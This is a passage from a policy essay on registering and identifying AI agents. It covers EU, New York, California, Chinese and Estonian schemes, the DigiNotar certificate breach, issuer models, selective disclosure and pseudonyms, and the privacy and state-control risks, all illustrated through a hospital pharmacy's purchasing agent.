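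Most entries will be public and readable by software under the European Commission's *Article 71*. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Providers of systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, register with national authorities instead.

An entry relies mostly on the provider's own statements. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database, the European Commission asks providers to prove their identity and upload a declaration of conformity, in which they state that the system meets the Act's requirements. Only biometric systems also need a certificate from an outside assessment body, which a national authority must have authorised to issue them. The EU therefore has something close to approval, as well as registration, for this small group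 of systems, but nobody in the scheme certifies that a key belongs to a particular operator.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. The amendment didn't postpone the article on registration. Henning (2026) pointed out in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that companies might therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026, in a database that the Commission doesn't expect to open until the second half of 2027. But the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so a provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to register yet.

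The database will have gaps even when it opens. The Act exempts systems on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system sold before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". The final amendment keeps this exemption and extends it to later copies of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

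The pharmacy's agent probably won't appear in the database, because ordering medicines isn't on the list of high-risk uses. If it did appear, the entry would describe the system in general, so it wouldn't help the wholesaler recognise a fake ID.

### Companies in New York and auditors in California

New York registers companies rather than systems. Its RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and developers of these models must register if they and their affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). These companies may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state, even in part, without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a share of the costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

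The statement names the company, its contacts and, if the company is privately held, its owners, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The company must renew it every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, though a state spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would act against companies that don't register.

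A company gets this registration by filing and paying, without having to pass a test, although it resembles a licence. Registered companies must send New York a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and they must publish their safety frameworks. A new state centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help to review those frameworks (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). None of these measures requires the state to approve a model before its release.

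A California bill, AB 1405, in the version the state's Assembly passed in 2025, would require anyone who carries out an AI audit required by state law to enrol with a state agency first. The agency would publish information about enrolled auditors and take reports of misconduct by them. Auditors would enrol by paying a fee and supplying information, with no exam, so the list would help people identify an auditor they want to report without showing whether that auditor is competent.

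Such a list could become more useful as more laws require audits. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers' safety compliance from the start of 2027. But an AB 1405 auditor would check AI systems, and the bill doesn't assign anyone to inspect the companies that issue identities to agents.

### Identities for agents in China and Estonia

China and Estonia want to identify the agents themselves. China's first national standard on how agents connect with each other has seven parts and includes a single framework for managing their identities. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, describes the aim as a "closed-loop system" for all AI agents.

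This may not bind anyone, although the phrase suggests it will. Most Chinese national standards are voluntary, and the plan is to let companies plug into standardised components. A voluntary standard can still become compulsory in practice if regulators or large platforms insist on it.

Estonia moved in June 2026 to give AI agents digital identities. According to Biometric Update's *Identity emerges as governance layer for agentic AI*, the aim is to make agents accountable and traceable and to link them to a person. Estonia is well placed to try this because its residents already sign documents with a state-issued digital identity. Linking an agent to a person would help the wholesaler find somebody to question about an order, but that person may not be authorised to buy medicines for the hospital.

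| Scheme | Job | What it records | Who can look it up | Does it bind? | Running in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Registration | Providers and listed high-risk systems; public bodies' use of them | Everyone, except for the closed section | Yes | No; expected in the second half of 2027 |
| New York | Registration | Large developers of the most powerful models | The state receives the statements; safety frameworks are public | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | The portal is open |
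| California's AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | People and firms that audit AI systems | Everyone | Only if it becomes law | No; the 2025 text set a date of 1 January 2027 |
| China's standard | Vouching | Agents' identities | Unclear | Probably voluntary | Announced |
| Estonia's plan | Vouching | Agents and the people linked to them | Unclear | Unclear | Planned |

### What national identity systems can establish

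Most countries already have an identity system for people and a register of businesses, but these may not be enough to identify an agent's principal. On 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well such systems answer the questions a government service should ask before dealing with an agent. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports her ratings. The last column applies them to the pharmacy.

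| Question | Rating | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the action? | Strong | The pharmacist can prove who she is |
| On whose behalf does the agent act? | Partial | It may be unclear whether she ordered for the hospital or for herself |
| May this person represent the organisation? | Weak | Her appointment may be recorded only in the hospital's own files |
| Is this action within the agent's authority? | "To be built" | No public system can show whether the agent may buy opioids |

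These are one specialist's ratings of national systems in general, and some countries do better. In Finland, online services can check in real time whether a person is authorised to act for another person or an organisation.

The missing parts already matter, because some governments let agents handle official business. An Abu Dhabi service renews people's disability cards and companies' trade licences before they expire. In Ukraine, citizens can request an income certificate from an agent by chat. Both services run on government platforms, so the government knows which agent it is dealing with. An outside agent that files a tax return for a company would be much harder to check.

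Eichholtzer proposes recording every grant of authority in a standard way. The record would name the principal, whoever made the grant and whoever may use it. It would also list the permitted acts, their limits, whether the grant is still valid, whether several people have to act jointly, and whether the recipient may pass it on. OAuth tokens can carry much of this, but a token can't establish that the person who approved it had the right to do so. To check that, somebody has to connect the token to the business register, and the register has to list who may represent the business.

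The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency for communications standards, started the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI on 9 July 2026 with the support of 54 governments. The group can't issue standards. It hands its reports to standards bodies, mainly an ITU committee whose earlier work includes the format for the certificates that secure websites use. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs the focus group, wants to avoid repeating what happened with people's digital identities, which still work poorly across borders after years of effort.

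The group planned its first in-person meeting for 30 November 2026, and NIST is running its own project in parallel, so international rules are probably some years away. The World Bank advises governments not to wait for them. It suggests they decide who issues and withdraws authority, then test one kind of transaction, from granting that authority to withdrawing it.

### The DigiNotar failure

An attacker who breaks into an issuer can also use it to impersonate others. In July 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and used its systems to issue over 500 false ones. One was valid for every Google web address. Browsers trusted DigiNotar, so anyone who had this certificate and could redirect a user's traffic could pose as Gmail without triggering a warning. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 IP addresses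 that had encountered the false Google certificate, nearly all in Iran.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in the same month. It withdrew the false certificates it found but missed the Google one, and it didn't warn the public. An Iranian user exposed the Google certificate at the end of August. His Chrome browser had a built-in list of the issuers that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it.

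Browser makers then rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, including genuine ones on Dutch government websites, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. DigiNotar had passed outside audits, but Fox-IT found weak passwords and outdated software on its systems. An audit of an organisation that vouches for others can therefore miss serious weaknesses.

Google wasn't a customer of DigiNotar and could have done nothing to secure DigiNotar's servers. The hospital would be in the same position. If the wholesaler accepts certificates from 100 issuers, a thief who breaks into any of them can get a certificate in the hospital's name. Suppose each issuer has a 0.5% chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break-in is then

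1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The wholesaler can cut the risk back to 0.5% by noting which issuer the hospital uses and rejecting certificates from the other 99. Chrome's list did this for Google. If the wholesaler required certificates from two particular issuers, a thief would have to break into both. The probability of that is 0.005², or 0.0025%. But a failure at either issuer would then stop the agent from ordering.

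Browser makers also introduced public transparency logs for certificates after such failures. The hospital could monitor these logs for certificates it never requested, much as a publisher can monitor Sigstore's log.

### One issuer, several issuers or none

A single central issuer is the simplest arrangement for the wholesaler, which would have one key to trust and one place to complain. But a single flaw can then affect everyone who relies on that issuer. In 2017, researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards that could let an attacker calculate a card's private key from its public key. The flaw reached so many people because they all depended on the same supplier. Because the central issuer had a record of every card, Estonia was able to suspend the affected certificates until people updated them.

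Setting up a central issuer is hard even inside one government. Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that his office planned to begin trials in the autumn. The wholesaler would need an issuer that foreign hospitals and private companies also accept, which would be much harder to set up.

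When issuers compete, an applicant can go elsewhere if one is slow, expensive or unfair. Drake's proposed registry would work this way, with several registrars sharing one set of records. But issuers also compete for customers, and a careless one saves money by checking less, while other organisations suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. Accreditation is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the accreditor is willing to exclude a large issuer. The Dutch government's websites depended on the certificate issuer DigiNotar, so the decision to stop trusting it harmed many people who had done nothing wrong.

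With self-issued identities, an agent's operator makes its own key and earns a reputation by using it honestly. Nobody can refuse the operator an identity, and a thief has no issuer to break into. But a new identity costs nothing, so a fraudster can easily replace one that has lost its reputation. Suppose the wholesaler gives credit to any customer who has paid for 20 orders in advance, and those orders cost a fraudster €1,000 in fees and unwanted goods. If the wholesaler then allows €3,000 of credit, the fraudster can take the goods, abandon the key and make a €2,000 profit. To prevent this, the wholesaler has to keep the credit limit below the cost of building a new reputation, so honest newcomers also have to wait a long time for a useful amount of credit.

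| Arrangement | What one break-in exposes | Who can refuse an operator | Hardest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central issuer | Every identity | The issuer, with no alternative | Its power over everyone who needs an identity |
| Competing accredited issuers | Every identity, if services accept any issuer for any name | Each issuer, but others may accept | Issuers that check too little |
| Self-issued keys with a reputation | One operator's identity | Nobody, though services can still turn it away | Cheap new identities |

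For prescription medicines, competing issuers seem the best of these options, with the wholesaler recording which issuer each hospital uses. Reputation alone would not be enough, because the wholesaler needs its customer's legal name.

### Surveillance through linked records

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, companies can combine what they know about it. For the pharmacy, this would reveal business information, such as which medicines the hospital is short of. A personal agent's records could expose far more, including its user's illnesses, travel and friends.

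How a service checks an agent's authority affects who can collect records of the agent's transactions. If the service queries a central register for each transaction, the register's operator can see who deals with whom and when. If the agent carries signed evidence of its authority, the service can check that evidence without contacting the issuer, so the issuer learns nothing from its use. But unless the service also checks for revocations, it may accept authority that has since been withdrawn.

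Signed evidence can still reveal too much to the service. With selective disclosure, the agent shows only some of the facts in a credential. The issuer computes a hash of each fact together with a random value and signs the list of hashes. The agent then sends the signed list, along with the facts it wants to reveal and their random values. The wholesaler recomputes those hashes and looks for them in the list. A credential for the pharmacy's agent might look like this, with invented entries:

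| Fact | Random value | Hash in the signed list | Revealed to the wholesaler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for the hospital | 8f2a | c41e | Yes |
| May order prescription medicines | 19d7 | 70ab | Yes |
| Monthly budget of €60,000 | a3b8 | 2d16 | No |
| Name of the pharmacist | 77e1 | b805 | No |

Without the random values, the wholesaler could work out the budget by hashing every plausible amount until one matched. It would then know how much it could charge.

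The signed list looks the same every time the agent shows it, so two wholesalers could compare lists and find that they serve the same agent. The issuer can prevent this by issuing a batch of single-use credentials, or the agent can use a zero-knowledge proof instead of showing the list. Neither method stops a powerful service from demanding every fact as a condition of doing business, but a law could limit what services may ask for.

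Pseudonyms deal with linking more directly. The agent could compute a different identifier for each service by hashing a secret together with the service's name:

- H(secret, wholesaler.example) = 7c19
- H(secret, courier.example) = e2d4

The wholesaler would always see 7c19 and could build a history of that customer. The courier couldn't tell that e2d4 was the same agent. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an accredited issuer has certified the secret, which also prevents one agent from inventing extra pseudonyms at the same service.

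Pseudonyms protect both honest and dishonest users. If the wholesaler catches 7c19 cheating, it can't warn the courier about e2d4, because it doesn't know that the two pseudonyms belong together. Somebody could keep a sealed record of which pseudonyms belong together and open it on a court's order, but that record would be worth stealing, and a government could change the rules for opening it. A pseudonym would also hide little about a hospital that buys physical goods, because the parcel needs an address.

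### People who run their own systems

Registers can exclude people who run an open-weight model on their own computer. The World Bank recommends that public services accept only verifiable agents and keep a register of trusted ones. It also recommends a non-digital route for people who can't use agents or choose not to. This would help a pensioner without a computer, but not a programmer whose home-made agent isn't on the register. Private gatekeepers could also shut people who run their own models out of commercial websites.

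The usual reply is to require identities only where the stakes are high, as Chan and colleagues propose. Existing laws do something similar. New York's thresholds leave out hobbyists and nearly all small companies, and the EU's duty depends on a system's purpose. If the wholesaler required an ID only for prescription medicines, someone could still use a home-made agent to buy plasters.

The limits can be criticised both for missing too much and for being easy to extend. A small company with a dangerous agent is left off New York's register because its revenue is too low. A rule that applied only to orders above €500 would miss ten orders of €490 unless the wholesaler added up each customer's orders, which would require identifying the customer. Limits can also fall over time, since a government with a working register will find it easy to include one more kind of system.

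A high-stakes rule also doesn't lower the cost of getting an identity. A village clinic needs to buy prescription medicines as much as a large hospital does. If it can't afford an accredited issuer, it will have to order through a company that can, or by telephone.

### State control of agents

A government that runs the only issuer can stop an agent everywhere by withdrawing its identity. This would be welcome against an agent that was attacking hospitals, but the government could also do it to a journalist's AI research assistant. China's plan for a single identity framework is the clearest example of this risk. Democracies are considering similar powers over the models themselves. New York's governor is looking at mandatory "kill switches" to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

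The danger grows if the issuer also has to approve agents as safe, because to judge a personal agent it would have to inspect the agent's instructions and whatever the agent knows about its user. An issuer that only vouches for the operator needs neither. This is a strong reason to have separate bodies vouch for operators and approve agents, and to inspect instructions only in cases like the pharmacy's, where they concern medicines and budgets rather than someone's private life.

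One proposal is to require IDs only for the agents of businesses and governments, and to let people run personal agents under an ordinary user account. A court could order the account's provider to disclose the user's name after a crime. This exemption would remove many of the most sensitive records, but a fraudster could call his agent personal, and a freelancer's agent is often used for both personal and business tasks. The proposal also depends on courts willing to refuse a government's request, which people in many countries can't count on.

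Selective disclosure and pseudonyms offer little protection here, because they hide information from the services an agent visits but don't stop the state from refusing to certify the agent. Competing issuers in several countries would help more, because the wholesaler could keep accepting a foreign certificate after the hospital's own government had withdrawn its approval. A government could respond by forbidding companies on its territory to accept foreign certificates.

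Citizens will be able to look up a company's hiring software in the EU database, but the systems that police and border guards use will be in a section closed to the public. People who want to know whether the police use a fraud detector at all will still have to rely on the Commission and national authorities to check for them, though there may be good reasons to hide how such a system works.
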